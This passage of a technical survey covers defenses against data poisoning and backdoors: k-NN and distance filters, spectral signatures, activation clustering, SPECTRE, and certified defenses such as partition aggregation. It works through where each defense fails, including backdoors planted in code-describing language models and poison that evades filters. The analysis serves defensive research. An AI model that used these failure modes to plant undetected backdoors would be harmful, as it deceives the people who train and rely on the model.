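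If there are m altered frogs and k is more than 2m, the altered frogs can never be a majority of any sample's neighbors. The defender doesn't know m, but Peri and colleagues found that values of k between one and two times the size of the largest class worked well. For the vote to be correct, there must also be enough unaltered airplanes nearby. In their tests, the defense became less reliable when the airplane's class had fewer than about 70% as many samples as the other classes, but duplicating the samples in that class fixed the problem.

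*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested the Deep k-NN filter against a stronger attack on a small dataset of 50 images per class. With 5 poisoned images, setting k to 10 stopped the attack completely. With 10 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time when k was 10, and k had to rise to about 22 to stop it. When the poisoned images outnumbered the images in the target image's true class, most of them passed the filter and the attack remained active. The filter was also less effective when the target image belonged to none of the dataset's classes. When the targets were flowers, for example, the attack succeeded 66% of the time even when k was 50.

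Aghakhani and colleagues also tried a distance filter against 25 poisoned images, half of a 50-image class. Removing 40% of the entire dataset lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. This fits the arithmetic for a half-poisoned class, where clean and poisoned samples are equally far from the center. Aghakhani and colleagues add that the poison has more influence on training as the filter removes clean samples.

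Deep k-NN needs a different majority from the one a distance filter needs. It compares the altered frogs with airplanes, not with honest frogs, so full authorship of a class does not necessarily defeat it. What happens to the tenth group's messages depends on whose writing they resemble:

- If the leadership's 1,500 messages imitate the ninth group, they will be surrounded by up to 6,000 honest messages from that group. The filter should remove them and leave the other 4,500 messages in the tenth class.
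- If all 6,000 messages imitate the ninth group, the two groups are evenly matched. The filter could delete many honest messages from the ninth group along with the imitations.
- If the tenth group invents a style that resembles nobody else's, its messages will mostly have each other as neighbors, all with the same correct label. The filter will remove almost none of them.

An invented style would also suit a group that wants to avoid recognition later.

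### Evaluations in 2026

Deep k-NN still performs well against the kind of attack it was designed for, even though it misses most of the poison. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) altered 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set to poison them, using three attacks at three strengths. Depending on the attack, the filter found an average of only 19 to 219 of the poisoned images, and between 46% and 91% of the images it removed were clean. Yet the attacks succeeded in at most 20% of trials with the filter, compared with 15% to 100% without a defense.

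It isn't clear why removing so little poison helped so much. In one case, the filter left 481 of the 500 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 95% to 90%, which seems too large a drop to result from losing about 200 of 50,000 images. Something other than the filter may therefore have contributed. The test also favored Deep k-NN in one respect, because each class has about 5,000 images and the honest images in the true class therefore outnumbered the poison by about ten to one.

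Han and colleagues' own filter compares samples with a few that an expert has already checked. With two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly removed about 200 clean images. When the researchers chose the checked clean images at random instead of taking the same number from each class, the filter wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200. A collector with checked samples from nine groups and none from the tenth might have a similar problem.

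Filters have done less well on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. The data contained 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. The detectors flagged the most suspicious 2%, about as many as were poisoned. Most configurations found no poison. The best one missed more than half of it and scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding all the poison and nothing else. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoning of language models can survive defenses that filter or rewrite the training data. Filters can still work well on other kinds of data. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter that groups recordings by learned representations removed over 98% of poisoned speech commands in most tests.

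Few of these tests resemble the collector's situation. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), backdoor research has mostly considered adversaries who control 5% of the training data or less, because an outsider has to avoid attracting attention. In Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, the adversary altered 10% of one class, or 1% of the whole training set, which left nine honest samples in that class for every poisoned one.

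## Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A neural network trained on poisoned data often represents a class's poisoned samples differently from its honest ones, which splits the class into two groups. Two widely used backdoor defenses look for this split. The spectral signature method scores each sample by its position along the direction in which the class varies most, and removes the samples with the highest scores. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and checks whether one of them is poison. Both methods have found nearly all the poison in experiments where it made up a third of a class or less. But the split alone doesn't show which group is honest, and both methods usually assume it is the larger one.

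### How the spectral method works

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, consider an outsider who takes images from one class, adds a small trigger such as a colored pixel, and gives them the label of the attacked class. The trigger is a strong clue to that label, so training tends to amplify it in the network's representations. The defense then works as follows:

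1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take one class and record the network's representation of each sample in it.
3. Average these representations and subtract the average from each one, so that the class is centered on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centered representations vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector, here called v.
5. Measure how far each sample lies from zero along v, and square the result. This is the sample's score.
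6. Remove the samples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples that the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The defender doesn't know which class the adversary attacked, so they remove the same number of samples from every class. A defender who expects 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 removes 750 images from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

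The word "spectral" refers to the singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added car pictures containing a trigger to the class "cat". The largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The poison had created a new main direction of variation. When they applied the method to the images themselves instead of the network's representations, the signal was too weak to detect.

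### What the guarantee requires

Let e be the class share, as before. Tran and colleagues call the honest and poisoned samples of a class spectrally separable if some cutoff distance from the class average, measured along v, meets two conditions:

- Less than a fraction e of the honest samples lie beyond the cutoff.
- Less than a fraction e of the poisoned samples lie within it.

The definition applies only when e is below one half. A lemma then gives a condition under which the groups must be separable. If neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, it is enough that

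(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ²/e.

The averages must be about 8σ apart when e is 9.1% and about 24σ apart when e is 1%. The distance must be larger when e is smaller because a small amount of poison adds little to the variance of the class, so the top direction may miss it. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, so the method may work at smaller distances.

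"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested its method by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, so that poison made up 4.8% or 9.1% of the class. In the 16 runs the paper highlights, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images with the trigger. One round of removal left no poisoned images in nine of the runs and at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the share of images with the trigger that the network assigned to the attacked class differed by less than one percentage point from that of a network that had never seen poison. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

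The method also worked on a varied class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets" and added cars with a trigger to it. The defense removed every poisoned car despite the differences between cats and dogs. This is mildly encouraging for a collector, since a group's honest messages may also cover several unrelated subjects.

### Where the scores cross over

As with the distance filter, if the averages of the two groups are D apart, the honest samples are centered eD from the class average and the poisoned ones (1 − e)D from it. The spectral method squares these distances. If v points from one group to the other and each group is tightly packed, then

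poisoned score / honest score = ((1 − e)D)² / (eD)² = ((1 − e)/e)².

The gap between the groups also determines how easily the method finds the right direction. The proof of the lemma shows that the gap adds e(1 − e)D² to the variance of the class along the line between the averages. Here are both quantities at several class shares:

| Class share | Poisoned score divided by honest score | Variance added by the gap |
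|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 100 | 0.08D² |
| 33% | 4 | 0.22D² |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25D² |
| 80% | 1/16 | 0.16D² |
| 100% | No honest samples | 0 |

The added variance is greatest when poisoned examples make up 50% of the class, so the method is most likely to find the direction that separates them from clean examples at that share. However, scores along that direction stop distinguishing the two groups at the same share.

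Real samples are spread out within each group. If both groups have the same spread along v, it adds the same amount to both average scores, so the difference between the averages is still (1 − 2e)D², which is zero at e = 1/2 and negative above it. Spread therefore brings the ratios in the table closer to 1 without moving the crossover.

When more than half of a class is poisoned, the method removes honest samples first. For example, members who know about the interception might write 4,500 of the tenth group's 6,000 messages, or 75% of the class. If they write so differently from the others that the two kinds of message form separate, tight groups, the 1,500 honest messages have scores nine times as high as the rest. The method removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned messages, so a collector who expects 1,000 will remove the 1,500 highest scorers, which include every honest message.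 Knowing the true number wouldn't help, because the collector would then have to remove 6,750 messages, more than the whole class.

When the group writes the whole class, there is no gap between honest and poisoned samples, and v is the direction in which the group's own writing varies most. That direction might run from shipping orders to birthday greetings. The method would then remove the most extreme orders or greetings, whether or not the group was trying to deceive anyone.

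### A measured failure at one half

Tamang's experiments, published in September 2026, include a class that was exactly half poison. Tamang measures the spectral method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.934 when 1% of the whole training set was poisoned, 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. At 10%, the method was barely better than guessing, even though the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images with the trigger.

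Tamang calls this failure unexplained. The squared scores may explain it, though Tamang did not test this. In CIFAR-10, an overall poison share of 10% gives a class share of 50%, and at that class share the average scores of poisoned and clean examples should be equal.

The earlier fall from 0.934 to 0.811 probably comes instead from how the AUROC was computed. Tamang replaced each score with its rank within its class, then compared the poisoned images with clean images from all ten classes. At an overall share of 5%, poison makes up a third of the attacked class. Even a perfect ranking can only place these images in the top third of their class, level with the top third of every clean class, which limits the AUROC to about 0.85. The limit is about 0.96 at an overall share of 1% and 0.78 at 10%.

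It is possible to correct for this effect and calculate the AUROC within the attacked class alone:

| Dataset | Overall share | Class share | Reported AUROC | Calculated AUROC within the attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
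| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.58 |

The corrected figures fit the algebra better than the reported ones. The spectral method worked well when the adversary's share of the class was 33% or less, but at 50% it did only slightly better than guessing. It kept that slight edge perhaps because the two groups had different spreads, which can make their scores distributed differently even when the average scores are equal.

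Results from one dataset at one class share are weak evidence for this explanation. A better test would be to poison 20% of CIFAR-10, which would raise the class share to 67%. If the explanation is right, the poisoned images should then score lower than the clean ones in their class, giving a within-class AUROC below 0.5.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for the same two groups more directly. They train a network on the untrusted data, record its last hidden layer's representation of each sample, and reduce each representation to ten numbers. They apply 2-means clustering to each class separately. This algorithm places two centers among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearer center, moves each center to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until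 the assignments stop changing.

In one test, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive movie reviews and labeled them negative. These reviews made up about 10% of the negative class. Clustering divided the class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the smaller group contained all the poisoned reviews and no others. On handwritten digits, the method was nearly perfect when 10%, 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned.

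However, 2-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a way to decide whether either one is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three ways.

The simplest method is to compare the clusters' sizes. In the activation clustering experiments, clean classes usually split roughly in half, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30. In a poisoned class, one cluster was usually about the size of the poisoned portion. A defender who believes that an adversary can have poisoned at most 20% of a class can therefore treat any cluster smaller than that as suspicious.

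The defender can also use the silhouette score to measure how well two clusters fit the data. A high score suggests that the class contains two groups, but the score is the same whichever group is poison. To choose between them, Chen and colleagues assume "that the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data" and call the smaller cluster poison. Without that assumption, the larger cluster could just as well be the poisoned one.

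The third test, exclusionary reclassification, does not depend on cluster size. The defender removes one cluster, trains a new model on the rest of the data, and uses it to classify the removed samples. If the cluster consists of stop signs that an adversary labeled as speed limits, the new model should mostly classify them as stop signs. This test worked best in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it assumes that the poison came from another class. All of the tenth group's messages have the correct label. If the two clusters share enough names and slang, a model trained on one will recognize the other, and both will pass. If they share very little, the model may assign either cluster, including the honest one, to another group.

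Chen and colleagues also suggest inspecting the clusters. For the movie reviews, they listed each cluster's main topics, and the smaller cluster stood out because its supposedly negative reviews contained the words "good" and "fun". This check depends on knowing what a negative review should look like. An analyst comparing two clusters of the tenth group's messages might see that one concerns football and the other shipments, but not know which is typical of the group.

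### A threshold on cluster size

Tamang's version of activation clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Without such a limit, the method would flag part of every clean class. When 28% of the X-ray class was poisoned, it found 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run, with no false alarms. In CIFAR-10, it found 96% of the poisoned images when they made up 33% of the class, just below the limit. When they made up 50%, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs.

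Tamang suggests that the threshold caused this failure. If the two clusters matched the clean and poisoned halves of the class, neither would have been small enough to flag. But Tamang did not examine the clusters, so they may not have separated the two halves. Tamang had also proposed combining the two defenses by averaging each image's spectral rank with its clustering flag. Since clustering flagged nothing, the combined method had the same AUROC as the spectral method alone.

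If clustering does separate the groups correctly, a threshold of 35% has three different effects on the tenth group's class, depending on how much of it is poison:

- Up to 35%, the method flags the poison. If the leadership's 1,500 messages are the poisoned ones, it flags those 1,500.
- Between 35% and 65%, both clusters are too large, and it flags nothing.
- From 65% upward, the honest cluster is small enough to flag. If 4,500 messages are poisoned, the method flags the 1,500 honest ones.

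When the subject writes the whole class, both clusters contain the subject's own messages, and the method may flag whichever kind the subject writes less often. Raising the threshold would narrow the middle range but cause more false alarms in clean classes. Even at a threshold of 35%, the method flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two of the five runs on completely clean CIFAR-10 data.

### SPECTRE

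The original spectral method can also fail when there is very little poison. Its top direction is the one in which the whole class varies most, and this may have nothing to do with the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 125 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class that had 5,000 clean ones. The backdoor worked 63% of the time without a defense and 83% after the spectral method, because the method had removed clean images instead of poisoned ones.

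SPECTRE is designed to remove the clean samples' natural variation before checking for poison. It first reduces the representations to fewer dimensions, then estimates the average and covariance of the clean samples using robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers. The covariance describes how much the samples vary in each direction and how these variations are related. SPECTRE uses it to rescale the data so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Poison hidden in a direction of low variation now stands out. SPECTRE then scores each sample by a compromise between its overall distance from the average and its distance along the direction in which the whitened data vary most, and removes the highest scorers.

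Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE and the original spectral method against 15 backdoors that used pixels or repeating patterns as triggers. After the original method, 11 of the backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time, while after SPECTRE none worked more than 0.4% of the time. SPECTRE also removed all the poison in nine attacks that used correctly labeled images. In five of those attacks, the original method found at most one poisoned image.

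The theorem behind SPECTRE's estimates requires clean samples that follow a Gaussian distribution, and the number of samples required grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues reduce the dimensions first because their representations have 4,096 dimensions and each class has only about 5,000 images. No single number of dimensions worked in every experiment, so SPECTRE tries several and chooses the one that makes the suspected poison stand out most. It also needs an estimate of how much poison there is.

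The largest attack in these tests added 500 images to a class of 5,000, making up 9.1% of the resulting class. Robust estimates describe the majority, so if most of the class were poison, they would describe the poison. Whitening would then make the honest samples stand out. If the adversary wrote the whole class, SPECTRE would remove the subject's least typical messages, as the simpler filters do.

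Other tests have found SPECTRE less reliable even when poisoned samples are a minority of the class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports a test in which the defender already knew which class was under attack. SPECTRE separated the poison from the clean samples on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its accuracy was never above 50%.

### Poison without a signature

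Poison may not stand out even when it makes up a small share of a class. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images that looked ordinary and had correct labels. For example, to make a model mistake a coffeepot for a deerhound, they altered pictures of deerhounds very slightly so that a network represented them much like pictures of coffeepots with a trigger. The trigger never appeared in the training data. Across ten pairs of classes, clean models correctly classified an average of 99% of new images with the trigger, compared with 44% for poisoned models.

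Saha and colleagues then gave the spectral method 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones from the attacked class, a class share of 11%, and removed the 135 highest-scoring images. The method caught no poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, 8 in another, and 55 in the last. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 on average, so in most pairs the poisoned images looked more typical of the class than the clean ones did. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the small separation between the two groups, as the lemma would also suggest. The ratio of 64 calculated for this class share applies only if v points from one group to the other.

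The training method may have helped the attack. Saha and colleagues adjusted only the final layer of a pretrained network, so training on the poisoned data could not change the representations that the defense examined.

Correct labels may also make a subject's poison hard to find. When Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the network did not separate them nearly as well as it separated digits with different labels. They suspect this was because training never required it to tell the three digits apart. Similarly, training a network to recognize the tenth group does not require it to distinguish the group's honest messages from its artificial ones. But correct labels do not always hide poison. SPECTRE found all of it in the nine attacks described above, where the adversary had made the images hard to recognize, which encouraged the network to rely on the trigger.

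Subtle triggers can cause similar problems for clustering. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 samples do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) found that the spectral method failed in more than three-quarters of the cases they tested on tabular data.

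### Settings that depend on the amount of poison

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied language models that write short descriptions of code. Their attack made a model describe any code containing a trigger as safe. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data with one of three kinds of trigger, and tried 28 settings of the spectral method against each combination. Each setting specified how many directions to use instead of just the top one, how much data to remove, and which model to take the representations from.

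The usual settings often worked poorly. In one case with 5% poison, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time with the usual settings, but only 4% with the best ones. With 10% poison and the same kind of trigger, it worked 99% of the time even with the best settings. Le and colleagues found the best settings by measuring how often each backdoor still worked, which they could do because they had planted the triggers themselves, whereas a real defender would not know what to test.

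The best number of directions depended on how much poison there was. At 1% poison, the backdoor survived 11% of the time on average when the method used ten or more directions, and 98% of the time when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked better, but the difference was small compared with the uncertainty. A defender therefore needs some idea of the amount of poison before choosing how many directions to use.

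Le and colleagues suggest a way to detect heavy poisoning. A model trained on heavily poisoned data does unusually well on test data that contain the same poison, because the trigger makes the expected answer easy to predict. If the model's test score is much higher than published scores for similar models on a standard benchmark, the data probably contain a lot of poison. The collector would struggle to apply this check to its classifier's accuracy on the tenth group's messages, because there is no public benchmark for them and any test set taken from the same interception would have the same author.

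## Certificates that count poisoned samples

Filters and clustering methods sometimes miss poisoned samples. Another kind of defense leaves the poison in the data and limits its effect. It comes with a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction can't change if an adversary adds, removes or alters at most a stated number of training samples. The proof covers every possible attack within that limit. However, the limit is usually a small part of one class, and an adversary that writes a whole class far exceeds it.

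### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. The method, usually called DPA, has four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, which is a whole number that depends only on that sample. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to assign the sample to one of k partitions.
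3. Train one model on each partition, with fixed random seeds so that the same partition always produces the same model.
4. Show each new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the sample, so an adversary who adds one cannot move other samples into different partitions. Each added or removed sample therefore affects one partition, one model and one vote.

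The certificate follows from this. Suppose the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b. At worst, a changed sample makes one model switch from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After r changes the lead is still at least

a − b − 2r,

so the prediction is safe as long as r is less than (a − b)/2. If 1,000 of 1,200 models vote "tenth group" and 104 vote "ninth group", the lead is 896, and an adversary needs at least 448 changes to produce even a tie. The lead can never exceed k, so the certificate can never exceed k/2. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may land in another partition.

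More partitions raise the ceiling but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi report the median certificate, the number of changes at which the method still provably classifies half of the test images correctly:

| Dataset | Partitions | Ceiling (k/2) | Median certificate | Median as a share of an average class | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 600 | 448 | 7.5% | 95.9% |
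| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 1,500 | 509 | 8.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 25 | 9 | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 250 | 125 | 5 | 0.1% | 55.7% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 25 | 20 | 2.2% | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 50 | 4 | 0.4% | 55.9% |

On the digits, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions multiplied the ceiling by 2.5 but raised the median by only 14%, because a typical single model's accuracy fell from 77% to 50%. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, more partitions lowered the median. The traffic signs have only about 900 images per class, so a certificate of 20 covers a larger share of a class there than a certificate of 9 does in CIFAR-10, but none of these medians reaches a tenth of a class.

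### Six thousand messages from one group

Like MNIST, the collector's dataset has 60,000 samples in ten classes of about 6,000 each. If the collector hashes its messages into 1,200 partitions, each partition receives about 50 messages, of which about five come from the tenth group. On average, about eight partitions would contain none from that group, so it could influence about 1,192 votes. A certificate with 1,200 partitions covers at most 600 changes, so DPA certifies no prediction against the tenth group, whichever group is predicted.

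This is probably too pessimistic for the other nine groups. DPA's proof assumes that a model trained on one bad sample may vote for anything, and it does not account for the fact that all of the tenth group's messages carry that group's own label. With only that label, the tenth group would struggle to make a model confuse the third group with the fourth.

A ceiling of 6,000 would require 12,000 partitions of five messages each. Five messages can come from at most five of the ten groups, and a model normally can't predict a group that is missing from its partition. The ninth group wrote 6,000 messages, so at most 6,000 models can vote for it, however many partitions there are. The certificate is half the lead in votes, which puts a second ceiling at 3,000. In general, DPA cannot certify a prediction against more changes than half the number of samples in the predicted class. If the classes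 are equal in size, an adversary that writes one whole class writes twice as many samples as the best possible certificate could cover.

### Which clean dataset?

A certificate compares the collector's classifier with one trained on a clean dataset, and it applies only if the two training datasets differ by few enough samples. When an outsider attacks, the clean dataset is easy to imagine because it is whatever the collector would have had without the outsider. If only the leadership of the tenth group knows about the interception, the collector can still imagine removing the leadership's 1,500 messages and keeping the other 4,500.

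When the whole group knows, removing its messages removes the entire class. A classifier trained on the remaining 54,000 messages has no "tenth group" label, so it can't reproduce a prediction of "tenth group". Under any method, not only DPA, a certificate for a prediction must therefore be smaller than the number of samples in the predicted class.

The collector would rather compare its classifier with one trained on what the group would have written if it had thought nobody was reading. Replacing the group's messages this way takes 6,000 removals and 6,000 additions, or 12,000 changes. The collector doesn't have the replacement messages, and they may not exist.

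A certificate also guarantees only that the collector's classifier agrees with the clean one. If the clean classifier would have mislabeled a certified message, the collector's classifier gives it the same wrong label.

### Overlapping training sets

Bagging, a much older technique, trains each model on a random subsample of the data, so one sample can influence several models. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that this also provides a certificate. Suppose each model sees s samples, drawn with repeats allowed, and an adversary has altered a fraction p of the dataset. A subsample avoids every altered sample with probability (1 − p)^s. The adversary can therefore influence up to 1 − (1 − p)^s of the votes, and the winner's lead, as a fraction of all votes, must be greater than

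2 × (1 − (1 − p)^s).

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each on a subsample of 100 images, and certified correct predictions for 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned training images. These certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty because nobody can train a model on every possible subsample.

Suppose the ninth and tenth groups each write 10% of the data. A model can vote for the ninth group only if its subsample includes at least one of that group's messages, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^s. The ninth group's lead therefore can't exceed 1 − 0.9^s, but the certificate requires a lead of more than 2 × (1 − 0.9^s). The lead is at most half the required threshold whatever the subsample size s, so changing s doesn't help.

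*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improves on DPA by deliberately overlapping the models' training data. It cuts the data into kd small partitions and gives each one to d of kd models. As in DPA, each model trains on 1/k of the data, and each sample influences 1/k of the models. The method then checks how the d models that a sample can influence currently vote. A model that already votes for the runner-up can't shrink the lead, so the worst case is often milder than DPA assumes. This raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. It would not help against the tenth group, because nearly every model would still train on some of its messages.

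All of these certificates treat each prediction separately, as if the adversary could choose new poisoned samples for every message. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how many predictions a single set of poisoned samples could change. That better fits a collector who trains a classifier once and runs it on thousands of messages.

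### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Other methods of this kind may be unable to improve much on DPA. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify an input accurately, no defense can tolerate more than N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N, up to a constant factor. DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit when each partition has just enough data for an efficient learner. To tolerate 6,000 bad messages out of 60,000, the collector would need a learner that is accurate with roughly ten messages covering all ten groups.

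Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. Each proof includes an attack that defeats every reasonable learner, and a subject could carry out two of the three attacks.

In one task, the inputs have nothing in common, so a learner can only memorize the right label for each. The attack removes every training sample of one input, so the learner has to guess that input's label. The tenth group does much the same by never mentioning shipments.

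In another example, the samples of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, and the learner assigns an input to the class with the nearest center. The attack leaves all labels alone and alters samples in the second-nearest class until its center is slightly closer to the input than the correct class's center. The share of the class it must alter equals the total variation distance between the class's old and new distributions. If this distance is 0.3 and there are ten equal classes, the adversary alters 30% of one class, or 3% of the data. To do this, the tenth group would need to change 1,800 of its 6,000 messages, all still correctly labeled, to imitate the ninth group closely enough that some of the ninth group's messages look more like the tenth's.

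The attack in the remaining task swaps the labels of two classes, which a subject cannot do.

The conjecture also suggests that certificates against ordinary attacks can be improved by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained DPA's models on more varied altered copies of each image, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned samples DPA could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy. The number tolerated remains small for harder tasks. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on 1.28 million shrunken ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, using between 3 and 16 partitions. With 16 partitions, no certificate can cover more than eight changes, while an average class has about 1,280 images.

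### Certificates against false labels

Certificates are much larger when the adversary can only change labels. Levine and Feizi's version of DPA for this case trains every model on all the training samples, but with only the labels from its own partition. Models trained this way need few labels, so the collector can use many more partitions. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 392 changed labels with 1,000 partitions, compared with 9 changes for ordinary DPA with 50 partitions.

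In the most striking result, a classifier tells handwritten 1s from 7s. An algorithm first divides 13,007 training images into two clusters without looking at their labels. Each image's label then counts as one vote on which cluster is which digit. Because the clusters match the digits well, an adversary has to change almost half of the labels to reverse the outcome. The classifier was right on 95.5% of test images, and all of these predictions were certified against 5,952 changed labels, or 45.8% of the training set.

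Although 5,952 is close to 6,000, the certificate assumes that the content is honest and the labels may be false, which is the reverse of the collector's situation. The tenth group changes no labels, so the certificate would apply in full but would not cover the attack. The group could also influence the clusters, since the algorithm computes them from content that the group wrote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tightens certificates of this type by working out how each model responds to changed labels instead of assuming the worst, but it too considers only changes to labels.

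### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training sample, usually by adding random noise during training. A learner is ε-differentially private if changing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing m samples, one after another, multiplies it by at most

e^(mε).

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. They measure an attack by how far the resulting model is from what the adversary wants, with zero meaning complete success. By changing m samples, the adversary can't reduce this distance, on average, below e^(−mε) times its value for clean data. For ε = 0.1, this limit is 37% of the clean value with ten poisoned samples and 0.005% with 100. With the tenth group's 6,000 messages, it is less than 10^(−260) of the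 clean value, so the bound is useless. Ma and colleagues found that their own attacks did less damage than the bound allows, so privacy may protect a model better in practice than the bound guarantees.

A smaller ε makes the bound stronger. With ε = 1/6,000, all 6,000 messages together could change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. This limit also applies to correctly naming the tenth group. The classifier would be at most 2.7 times as likely to do so as one trained on any 6,000 samples in place of the group's messages, such as copies of other groups' messages with their own labels. A classifier trained on those copies would almost never name the tenth group, so the private one would hardly ever do so either. A guarantee strong enough to stop the group from misleading the classifier therefore also stops the classifier from learning about the group.

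### How recent certificates measure an attack

Recent work has extended certificates to more kinds of training and attack, but they still usually limit the adversary by number of samples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) includes adversaries who can change a small number of samples in any way. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact certificates for a model trained in the standard way, without partitions or added noise. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) consider adversaries who watch a model learn and adjust their poison in response, which a subject could do if it learned how the collector was responding.

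Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit both the number of altered samples and how far the adversary can alter each one. The second limit could be useful when one group writes the whole class, because a certificate could, in principle, allow small alterations to every sample. It would guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer as it would if the group had written naturally, provided that the messages the group sent differ only slightly from its natural ones. The collector would need a reason to believe that the differences are small, perhaps that people find it hard to change their writing habits for long. But a group that avoids a topic altogether has made a large change, even if its other messages look ordinary.

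### Counting authors instead of messages

Another option is to count adversaries instead of their samples. This idea comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert* that one malicious device can poison as many of its own samples as it likes, so a limit on poisoned samples makes little sense. One version of their method forms groups by hashing user IDs instead of samples, trains a separate model for each group, and takes a vote. The proof is the same as for DPA, except that half the lead is now a number of users. With MNIST images spread evenly over 1,000 simulated users in 500 groups, the method correctly classified 81% of test images and certified those predictions against 100 malicious users. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021)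 had earlier provided similar certificates with randomly chosen groups of users.

Voting by author requires each class to have several independent authors. If each of the ten groups in the collector's data is treated as one author with its own partition, each model is trained on only one label and always votes for it, so every message produces a ten-way tie. In the MNIST test, by contrast, each user had about 60 images, so the roughly 6,000 images of each digit came from at least 100 users.

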